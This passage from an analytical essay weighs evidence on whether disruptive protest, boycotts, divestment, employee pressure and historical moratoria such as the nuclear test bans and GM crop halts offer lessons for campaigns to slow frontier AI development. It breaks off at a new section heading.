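Partly in response to Extinction Rebellion, Parliament had already passed a law that year setting a maximum of ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance. The Public Order Act of May 2023 then made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to things or dig tunnels, allowed the police to search people without suspicion in some areas, and created an offense of interfering with "key national infrastructure". That infrastructure includes roads, railways, airports, oil and gas facilities and power stations. It also includes newspaper printing works, which Extinction Rebellion had blockaded for a night in 2020.

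The longest sentences came under the earlier law. In July 2024 a judge gave Hallam five years and four others four years each for planning the M25 protest, largely on the evidence of a Zoom call that a journalist had joined and recorded. The following March, the Court of Appeal cut the combined total from 21 years to 15 but said that prison was still justified. Plummer got two years and Holland 20 months for throwing the soup. One man got six months under the 2023 Act for walking slowly down a London road in a march.

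These laws apply to everyone, including groups that never blocked a motorway, and will also apply to British AI campaigners. Data centers are not on the Act's original list, but ministers can add to it by regulation, and in 2024 the government classed them as critical national infrastructure for other purposes.

### Did Just Stop Oil win?

When Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it was "hanging up the hi vis", it said it had won its first demand. This was roughly right. Labour had promised in 2023 to issue no new exploration licenses, and the government confirmed this in November 2025, though it also allowed some drilling next to existing fields.

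It is unclear whether the protests caused the promise. The International Energy Agency said in May 2021 that a path to net zero left no room for new oil fields. Labour opposed a new field called Cambo that year, before Just Stop Oil existed. Older groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were already lobbying for a halt. Keir Starmer, then Labour's leader, called the Just Stop Oil protesters arrogant. Conservatives called Labour "the political wing of Just Stop Oil" because the two shared a donor, which gave Labour a reason to drop the policy if it wanted distance from the group.

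Labour kept the policy anyway. The protests may have helped by putting oil licenses on the agenda and making Labour's position look moderate, or Labour may have already decided and kept its promise in spite of them. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, because there are no published memos from Labour's side like the ones Reagan's staff wrote about the nuclear freeze. It seems plausible that the protests made the policy a few percentage points more likely, but not 50.

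The group itself never became popular, though its members would say that popularity was never their aim. In 2023 about two in three Britons had an unfavorable view of it.

### What the experiments measured

Several researchers have tested whether disruptive protest helps or harms a cause, and at first sight they disagree.

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments in which Americans read about or watched protesters who either behaved moderately or did something more extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its tactics were extreme, and in five they also supported the cause less. People who already agreed with the protesters reacted in much the same way as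 everyone else. They thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt they had less in common with the protesters, and supported them less.

Two years later Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied the *radical flank effect*, the change, up or down, in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its radical ones. In two experiments with 2,772 people, participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group. Some also read about a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied that group's tactics separately from its goals. When the second group used radical tactics, the moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison, and people supported it more.

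Radical goals alone did not have this effect, so the experiment does not support the argument AI campaigners sometimes make that demanding a permanent ban will make a pause look like the sensible compromise. The argument might still be right.

Just Stop Oil's M25 protest then allowed a test outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, which was not involved, rose from about 50 to 53 percent. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

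The change was small, at three points, and there was no control group because nearly everyone in Britain had heard about the motorway protests. A United Nations climate summit also opened in Egypt that week and could have improved people's opinion of environmental groups in general. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who follow the news would have noticed both the summit and the protests.

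The German economists Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) avoided part of this problem by comparing people who happened to be interviewed just before a climate protest with people interviewed just after one. They used 24,535 interviews from a long-running German survey. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, and no group of respondents became clearly less concerned.

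| Study | Design | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Six experiments | Support for the disruptive movement | Lower in all six |
| Feinberg and colleagues | The same six | Support for its cause | Lower in five |
| Simpson and colleagues | Two experiments, 2,772 people | Support for a moderate ally | Higher |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Two surveys of the same 1,415 people | Support for Friends of the Earth | Up about 3 points |
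| Brehm and Gruhl | 24,535 interviews around protest dates | Concern about climate change | Up 1.2 points |

The third column accounts for most of the disagreement. In the same week, people can despise protesters who climb motorway gantries, feel a little warmer toward a group that only sends letters, and worry slightly more about the climate. Simpson's team, which included two of the three researchers from the earlier experiments, saw the second result as adding to the first.

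The remaining conflict is over whether extreme protests reduce support for the cause itself. They did in most of Feinberg's experiments but not in Germany. Attention may explain the difference. In an experiment, everyone reads about the protest, whether it is moderate or extreme. In real life, a moderate protest often gets no coverage, as happened with The Big One, so the fair comparison is between people who saw an extreme protest and people who saw nothing. For an issue that few people think about, the extra attention can outweigh the annoyance.

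Insulate Britain probably benefited from this, although it had declared that it had failed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a co-author of Ostarek's, told Transformer that the group's road blockades were unpopular but greatly raised the profile of home insulation, and that moderate groups working on it then made progress.

Attention can also turn people against a movement. In Germany, a group called Last Generation began gluing its members to roads in early 2022. The research organization More in Common found that the share of people there who said they supported the climate movement fell from 68 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2023. High energy prices and a bitter argument over a home heating law account for an unknown part of that fall. But it was far larger than the three-point gain for Friends of the Earth, and it affected the whole movement, including moderates.

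Violence seems to be worse for a movement than disruption. According to the Commons Library, Chenoweth later found that organized armed violence reduces an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effect of acts like stone-throwing is less clear.

### Who would gain from a radical flank in AI?

AI already has a small radical flank. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group, have chained themselves to OpenAI's doors. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group, spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Business Insider and The Verge covered the strike, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind, where others were fasting, responded. Michaël Trazzi, who had fasted outside DeepMind for a week, told Transformer that companies feel pressure when protesters come back every day and are "actually being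 annoying". Futurism reported that Trazzi has since helped organize a march on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which he called the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Others think this is too timid for people who believe everyone may die. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that researchers have warned for long enough and cites the climate activists who blockaded coal mines in Germany. Pho also noticed that AI safety advocates are less willing to take drastic measures than you would expect from how urgent they say the problem is.

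Press coverage is a poor guide to which side is right. Matthews describes a study of American students in the 1980s who built mock shantytowns on campus to make their colleges sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The tactic spread quickly because it got attention. But colleges with shantytowns sold their shares more slowly than colleges without them.

The experiments on radical flanks also depend on people having heard of a moderate group, which AI activism lacks. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century before the M25 protest, so viewers who disliked Just Stop Oil could sympathize with that group instead. Few people could name any AI safety group. If the first one they hear of is one whose members have chained themselves to a door, they have nothing to compare it with and may assume the whole movement is like it.

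A radical flank could also benefit Anthropic, which is probably the best-known organization that warns about AI and sounds moderate. If people treat the company as part of the same movement, activists who take risks campaigning for a freeze could make one of their own targets look like the reasonable voice on AI danger and raise support for whatever rules it prefers.

Disruption at an AI lab would also affect different people. The drivers on the M25 had no say over oil licenses, and annoying them had little effect on oil policy. AI lab employees include many who signed the July letter and a few, like Evan Hubinger, who have said publicly that the danger is real. *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave this as a reason to choose Anthropic over OpenAI, because employees who care about safety would argue about a man starving at their entrance.

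This is a decent argument for a hunger strike but a poor one for a blockade, because a hunger strike harms only the striker, unlike the tactics that put people off in Feinberg's experiments. Readers of the copy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed even about the hunger strike. One thought the strike would only reach people who already agreed and might encourage others to starve themselves for attention, and reported the post to the moderators. Another replied that effective altruists were too quick to assume such tactics don't work.

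In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat of violence from an activist reportedly linked to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence at once. An employee considering speaking up that week would have had to do so among frightened colleagues.

Employees matter here because one way big crowds topple governments is by persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying. In the original 323 campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth found that when a government used force against a campaign, large-scale defections by its security forces more than quadrupled the campaign's chance of success. In AI, the closest equivalent to a defecting soldier is a researcher who refuses to work on the next model. Only a few thousand people can train one, so a campaign that believes in this mechanism should probably count these researchers rather than marchers.

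However, the same article found that, contrary to its hypothesis, nonviolent campaigns were not significantly better than violent ones at producing defections, which weakens the case for that plan. The soldiers who changed sides were also abandoning governments that looked likely to fall, whereas an AI researcher who quits in 2026 may be leaving a company whose shares are still rising.

Nobody seems to have run a radical flank experiment about AI, although it would be inexpensive. Researchers could reuse Simpson's design with a moderate AI group, described to some participants as well known and to others as new, and a radical group that fasts, blocks an entrance or makes threats. They would also need a second sample of people who work at AI companies, because answers from the general public would not show whether a blockade makes an engineer more or less likely to resign.

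## Putting pressure on companies and their investors

An AI company needs engineers to train its models, customers to pay for them, and investors to cover its losses. Earlier campaigners who could not persuade a government to act often turned to a company's customers, suppliers or investors instead.

| Who | What they can withhold | When a company is likely to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Purchases | They have an easy alternative, and enough of them leave to hurt sales or growth |
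| Retailers and business clients | Access to many customers at once | A few of them dominate the market and can replace the product cheaply |
| Investors | New money and votes | The company must raise money soon, or shareholders can replace its directors |
| Employees | Skilled work | They are hard to replace, and the project they object to earns little |

### How British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients

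Monsanto sold its seed to farmers, mostly in America, who had little reason to care what British shoppers thought. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth therefore targeted the supermarkets. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, much of it under their own names, so a shopper who lost trust in one Sainsbury's ready meal might lose trust in the whole chain. Replacing GM soy was also cheap, because nobody could taste the difference and Brazilian farmers still grew mostly conventional soybeans.

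Iceland, a frozen food chain, was the first to promise to take GM ingredients out of its own-brand food. Its chairman, Malcolm Walker, a Greenpeace supporter, announced the decision in March 1998. The larger chains waited until the following year. In February 1999 the argument over Pusztai's potatoes returned to the front pages, and in March Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's made the same promise, although Sainsbury's had been selling the GM tomato paste. Sainsbury's also formed a buying group with foreign chains, including Carrefour in France and Migros in Switzerland, to find conventional supplies. Tesco, the biggest British chain, gave way at the end of April, in the same week as Unilever and Nestlé's British business.

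Walker had taken a small risk that might win customers. By April, Tesco risked being the last big chain still defending GM soy. Some governments had already started banning GM crops, so the chains could also guess that the rules would get stricter.

In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, Schurman (2004) argues that the food industry's structure was a main reason the European campaign worked. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, concludes more generally that campaigners can affect a technology more easily when buyers have more power over sellers than sellers have over buyers. But supermarkets gave way because it cost them little. When the supermarket chain Iceland switched its own-brand frozen vegetables to organic in 2000, sales fell and it reversed the policy within months.

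Schurman and Munro write in *Targeting capital* that the campaign had a negligible impact in the United States. But pressure on business clients did work there for one crop, potatoes. In 1999 and 2000 McDonald's and several large potato processors told their suppliers that they did not want GM potatoes, and Monsanto stopped selling them in 2001. A few companies bought a large share of the potato crop, and they could easily get ordinary potatoes. By contrast, most American soybeans went into animal feed and cooking oil, which few shoppers asked about.

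### What it did to the seed companies

In May 1999 analysts at Deutsche Bank sent investors a report titled "GMOs Are Dead". Monsanto's shares fell that year while the wider market rose, and in December it agreed to merge with a drug company, which soon separated the seed business from the rest. Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* credits protesters with forcing some of the world's largest firms to cut their investment in agriculture, concentrate on a few crops or sell their farm divisions. That probably gives protesters too much credit, because Monsanto had also borrowed billions of dollars to buy seed companies, and crop prices were low. American farmers kept planting its soybeans, which already covered more than half of the country's soybean land.

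Protest could also change what happened inside a company. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied German drug firms that had begun to use genetic engineering. The protests weakened the managers who championed it, divided senior leaders and made investments look less certain. Some firms then moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany, though they could still spend it on projects abroad. Whether a firm moved its money depended on how it made decisions.

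### Selling shares in oil companies

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania began asking the college to sell its fossil fuel shares in 2011. Swarthmore refused, but Unity College in Maine agreed in November 2012, as Bill McKibben's national tour was starting. Campaigners now put the total assets of institutions with some kind of divestment pledge at about $40 trillion.

Divestment totals that count all of a fund's assets can greatly overstate how much the fund is selling. In 2019 Norway's state investment fund, which owned about $1 trillion of assets, agreed to sell around $6 billion of shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas. It kept its shares in Shell and BP. Counting the whole fund would overstate the sale by a factor of more than 150.

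Supporters have two theories of how selling shares could hurt an oil company. One is that it raises the company's *cost of capital*, the return that investors demand for providing money. If enough people sell, the share price falls. The company then has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of cash, and some projects stop being worthwhile.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) calculates this effect at 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company whose investors had wanted a return of 8 percent a year would have to offer them 8.0044 percent. On $10 billion of shares, that is an extra $440,000 a year.

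The result depends on how much of American stock market wealth socially conscious investors own (less than 2 percent), what share of all firms they target (about a quarter), and how closely the shares they avoid rise and fall with the shares they keep (almost exactly). Because the shares are such close substitutes, other investors need only a tiny discount to buy the avoided ones instead.

A rough version of the sum shows why the effect is so small. Suppose that investors expect shares to earn 6 percent a year more than safe bonds, that the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, and that the correlation between the two groups is 0.93. The rise in the cost of capital is then

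0.06 × 0.25 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.4 basis points. The bracket with the division compares the money that refuses the shares with the money that will still buy them. The last bracket is the part of the targeted shares' ups and downs that investors can't get from other shares. If 80 percent of the money refused, the first bracket would be 4 instead of 0.02, and the cost of capital would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen think divestment would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

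The researchers also found that companies' share prices hardly changed when they entered or left the index that the largest social index fund tracks. A trade group for sustainable investing has a much higher estimate of the money involved, but even with that figure the effect is only 8 basis points, according to an interview in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

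However, Advisor Perspectives (2022) describes a 2019 study in which companies with markedly worse environmental and social scores had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher. Over a year, that is more than 300 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. But investors may demand higher returns from such companies because they expect lawsuits or new regulations, a reason that would apply even if nobody divested. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these companies pay more for capital than it is that divestment is the cause.

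Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares and voting instead of divesting. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the company's board. Exxon kept expanding its oil production, so three directors out of 12 were not enough to change its main business.

### The stigma argument

The other theory is that divestment makes an industry less respectable. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury argued this in a 2013 University of Oxford study, *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*. They accepted that other investors would buy most of the shares, but thought stigma threatened companies more than the sales did. A company with a bad reputation may have trouble hiring people and keeping suppliers, and regulating it is less politically risky. Restrictive laws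 followed almost every earlier divestment campaign they reviewed, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa.

Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation doesn't measure stigma, which depends on who sells and how publicly. A famous university with few oil shares could stigmatize oil companies more than a large pension fund that sells quietly. But the historical evidence for this effect is weak, because public anger about apartheid could have pushed both trustees to sell and legislators to pass sanctions. Legislators might then have passed the sanctions without any divestment.

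### A boycott that helped a rival

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to give up ChatGPT, began in January 2026 and grew quickly at the end of February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day on February 28. But the app's daily users in the United States were down only 2 percent from the previous week. Very few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so four times as many is still a small share of its users.

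QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, but according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that number combines people who cancelled a subscription, people who pledged to stop using ChatGPT and people who posted about the boycott. Alberto calculates in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that if ten million users left and 5 percent of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the $30 billion it was aiming for in 2026. OpenAI would also save the cost of answering the other 95 percent, who weren't paying.

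Some of the switching lasted. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose from roughly 4 percent of daily users among the leading apps in February to 10 percent in March, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and Apptopia put it at 13.1 percent in April. ChatGPT fell to 38.1 percent, although its share had been falling for months before the Pentagon deal. Total use of the apps rose 5 percent between February and March, and in April it was still 3.8 percent above February.

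So the boycott probably moved users from one frontier AI company to another without reducing AI use. That makes sense for someone who wants to reward a company for refusing surveillance work, but it is almost useless for someone who wants a freeze, because Anthropic also trains new models and could spend the extra revenue on the next one.

OpenAI did make a concession, agreeing with the Pentagon by March 3 to add limits on surveillance to the contract, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new wording a significant improvement but said it did not deal with autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Embarrassment seems a better explanation for the concession than lost revenue, since OpenAI gave way within days, before a boycott could have shown up in its accounts, and its own employees were also complaining.

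In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called for a much broader boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). He wants companies to stop building AI systems that nobody can reliably control. Marcus doesn't expect AI to cause extinction but thinks a catastrophe is a real risk. A boycott of every chatbot would avoid enriching a rival, but it would be much harder to join than QuitGPT, which asked people only to change apps.

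### Looking for AI's supermarkets

The closest match to a supermarket is a company, such as a bank or a software firm, that builds AI into products it sells under its own name. These clients matter to the labs. Alberto reports that Anthropic gets 40 percent of what businesses spend on language models and OpenAI 27 percent. Many business clients can also switch between labs' models fairly cheaply.

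Food companies could switch to conventional soybeans from Brazil without changing their products, but a bank that gave up frontier models would lose a tool its competitors still had. Campaigners would do better to ask for something that one lab could offer and another might refuse, such as letting outside inspectors see its training runs. A few large banks could then move their contracts to whichever lab agreed. This wouldn't produce a freeze, but it might pay for some of the inspection methods a freeze would need.

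The strongest pressure of this kind in 2026 came from the Pentagon, a client that wanted fewer restrictions. After Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

### Google's employees in 2018 and 2026

In March 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video under a program called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against it and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

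The employees had won, but Maven continued. Palantir took over much of the work, and its version later helped choose targets in the war on Iran. Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025.

Employees tried again in 2026 with less success. Fortune (2026) reported that in March nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons work, and that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. On April 27 more than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive to turn down classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

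Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain then sought union recognition to end military use of their work. In a vote of one union's members there, 98 percent backed the bid, Fortune (2026) reported. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

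The 2018 letter had several times as many signatures, from a company about half the size. Giving way also cost Google little money. Its managers had told staff that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million. By April 2026, Google had also seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. But The Next Web reported that in February Google had left a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google would still give up a particular weapons project, but not a general contract with the Pentagon.

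Training the next frontier model is far more valuable to an AI company than either. Stopping it would take many more employees than opposed Maven, and probably ones the company could not quickly replace.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

The public could not buy Anthropic shares until November 2026, so a university could not draw much attention by selling them. Now pension funds and endowments can hold the shares and students can demand that their college sell, so the stigma argument applies to AI in a way it didn't before.

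Anthropic's public offering adds little to the financial argument. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Zinner points out that later trading was between investors and did not change the amount Anthropic had raised. Google and Broadcom, which supply Anthropic with computing, also bought shares, and they are unlikely to vote for a slowdown that would reduce Anthropic's orders from them.

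Ordinary shareholders have little power to vote for one either. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and that a separate trust picks most of the directors. A victory like Engine No. 1's at Exxon would be practically impossible at Anthropic unless the founders agreed.

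The same rules protect Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company that may legally weigh a public mission against profit. This status shields its directors from investor lawsuits over safety decisions, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026). If the trust tries to appoint one particular director, or to remove that director without cause, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote.

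A campaigner who wants to influence Anthropic from inside would therefore do better to approach the trustees than the shareholders. When the company filed to go public, there were four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. They have a duty to the company's mission and could in principle choose directors who wanted to pause, but so far they have not done so.

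### Do AI companies care less about short-term profit?

Harrison argued in 2023 that campaigns against AI companies might win new safety policies but would not stop development, partly because AI developers respond less to short-term profit than seed companies did. OpenAI, for example, lost $540 million in 2022 and continued developing AI.

Events since then mostly support the part about profit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, but investors still bought the shares.

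The contrast with Monsanto is weaker than it looks, because Monsanto was also making a long-term bet. It sold hardly any GM seed in Europe, so the supermarkets cost it little immediate profit. They hurt it by making investors doubt that the business would grow. AI companies depend on the same kind of expectation. In April, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly warned that without faster growth the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts (Shopifreaks, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April*, 2026). A boycott that cost OpenAI 0.4 percent of its revenue would not matter much by itself, but it could delay a data center if it convinced lenders that growth was ending.

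Google is less exposed, because it can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits. Anthropic was probably most exposed before November, while it still had to persuade the public to buy its shares. Even after the $117 billion runs out, Anthropic can ask Google for another $10 billion, subject to conditions.

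## Winning a moratorium: nuclear tests and genetically modified crops

Google's promise to stay out of weapons work lasted less than seven years, and the company could end it without asking anyone. Governments can make a halt harder to undo, though they don't always. The nuclear powers' voluntary halt to testing in 1958 collapsed within three years, but their 1963 treaty lasted. Both that treaty and Europe's halt on GM crop approvals allowed much of the activity to continue, which helps explain why governments accepted them.

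### From Bravo to a voluntary halt

The designers of Bravo, the American nuclear test at Bikini in March 1954, expected a yield of about 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. A military analysis published in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) found that the fallout had made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. After the fallout made the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, ill, women in Japan started a petition against nuclear weapons. Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*, puts the number of signatures at 32 million, more than a third of the country's population.

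The American campaign was far smaller. SANE introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement in November 1957 and had about 25,000 members by the next summer, according to History News Network. But PeaceVoice cites polls from 1957 and 1958 in which 63 percent of Americans favored a test ban, so SANE was organizing people around a view that most Americans already held.

President Eisenhower worried about how testing looked abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and for four years they got their way. In March 1958, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe advised that the United States would soon be ahead in nearly every class of weapon, so a ban would preserve its lead. Four days later the Soviet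 Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop.

Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to halt testing for one year. All three nuclear powers hurried to carry out more tests in September and October, before the halt began.

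Protest had made testing embarrassing, and the Bethe panel had made stopping look cheap. Eisenhower probably needed both.

### Why the first halt collapsed

No treaty required the halt, and the talks to negotiate one stalled over inspections. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegates objected, with some justification, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error.

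*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 77 percent of Americans wanted the halt in nuclear testing to continue by late 1959. This support gave Eisenhower a reason to keep negotiating, but it couldn't settle how many inspectors the Soviet Union should admit. The two sides were getting closer to agreement in the spring of 1960 when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended any chance of a deal at that May's summit.

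Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. The halt had presumably only postponed some of these tests.

### A ban on the tests people could see

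The idea of banning only some tests was several years old by then. In January 1959, John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had suggested that the United States stop testing in the atmosphere and continue underground. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought this was politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for giving up on a full ban. Eisenhower proposed a version of it anyway that April. Khrushchev turned it down and kept insisting on a complete ban until 1963.

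The United States and the Soviet Union were closer to agreeing on a complete nuclear test ban than it looked. The Americans had first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then 8 to 10, and Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, to use a meeting with Khrushchev to help advance the test-ban talks. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but accepted a partial ban, which didn't need them because fallout from open-air tests drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

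Kennedy still had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. He promised them an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave most of the credit for the treaty to SANE and another group, Women Strike for Peace. But Burr and Montford's documents show that Kennedy also wanted a treaty to stop other countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. (China tested one 14 months after the treaty.) Protest probably had more influence on which tests stopped than on whether the superpowers made a deal.

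The treaty worked as a health measure, which the St. Louis teeth later confirmed, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little for arms control. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison exaggerates the increase because the earlier period includes the voluntary halt, but the treaty plainly didn't slow the weapons laboratories down.

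The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took away the campaign's best issue. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16 percent did. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Improved relations with the Soviet Union also contributed to the decline. But people had worried about fallout in their milk, and the underground tests that continued in Nevada didn't put it there. A treaty banning all tests took another 33 years.

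Campaigners could still reasonably have accepted the partial ban. By July 1963 Khrushchev was refusing even one inspection, so the alternative was probably no treaty.

### Kazakhstan's miners and the last Soviet tests

Underground nuclear tests were hidden from the public until they leaked. In February 1989, two tests at the Semipalatinsk site in Soviet Kazakhstan released radioactive gas, which Geiger counters detected in a nearby military settlement. On February 26, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov was supposed to read his poems on television but instead called for a public meeting about the tests. About 5,000 people came two days later. They founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the American and Soviet test sites, and collected more than a million signatures in weeks.

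The military paused testing for five months and then resumed. Its October 19 test had a yield of 20 to 75 kilotons, according to the movement's own timeline, *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement (Kazakhstan, USSR), Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1990). By then coal miners in Karaganda had joined the campaign. They declared that they would strike if there was one more explosion, and would stay out until the Soviet president ended testing by decree. Sorbello and Fisk (2025), in *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon*, quote the miners' warning that every major enterprise in the republic would join them.

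No more tests took place at Semipalatinsk. That December the Soviet government admitted it had cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for the year because of the movement, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*. The other seven went ahead, three of them before the movement existed.

Nursultan Nazarbayev, the republic's new Communist leader, also quietly supported the movement, and the Kazakh parliament voted unanimously in November to ask Moscow to consider closing the site. Sorbello and Fisk write that the Soviet parliament adopted a resolution to close Semipalatinsk that month, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database reports that a similar resolution lacked the votes. In early 1990 the government offered to close the site by 1993 after 27 more tests, and the movement refused. It also refused to let the tests move to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic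 island site, and formed an alliance with people living there. The military held one last test on Novaya Zemlya in October 1990. Nazarbayev closed Semipalatinsk in August 1991.

Harrison's low estimate for Kazakhstan is about the later decision to give up its nuclear weapons. Protest almost certainly did more to stop the tests than to bring about that decision, since the government gave protest as its reason for stopping them. But the Soviet state was losing control of its republics in 1989, and ten years earlier the police would probably have arrested the organizers.

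### A halt that no treaty requires

None of the five original nuclear powers has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, even though the treaty banning all tests isn't in force. It needs ratification by 44 listed countries, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

The norm is under strain. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but none had followed eleven months later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. American officials also accuse China of conducting a very small test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data inconclusive and notes that short-notice inspections, which could help settle such cases, are not available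 until the treaty enters into force. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (October 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

This halt has lasted ten times as long as the one that began in 1958. The end of the Cold War and better seismometers helped. The nuclear powers also needed tests less by the 1990s, because they had data from about 2,000 explosions and could check old weapons with computer simulations. AI companies have no comparable substitute for training runs.

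### How five governments stopped GM crops

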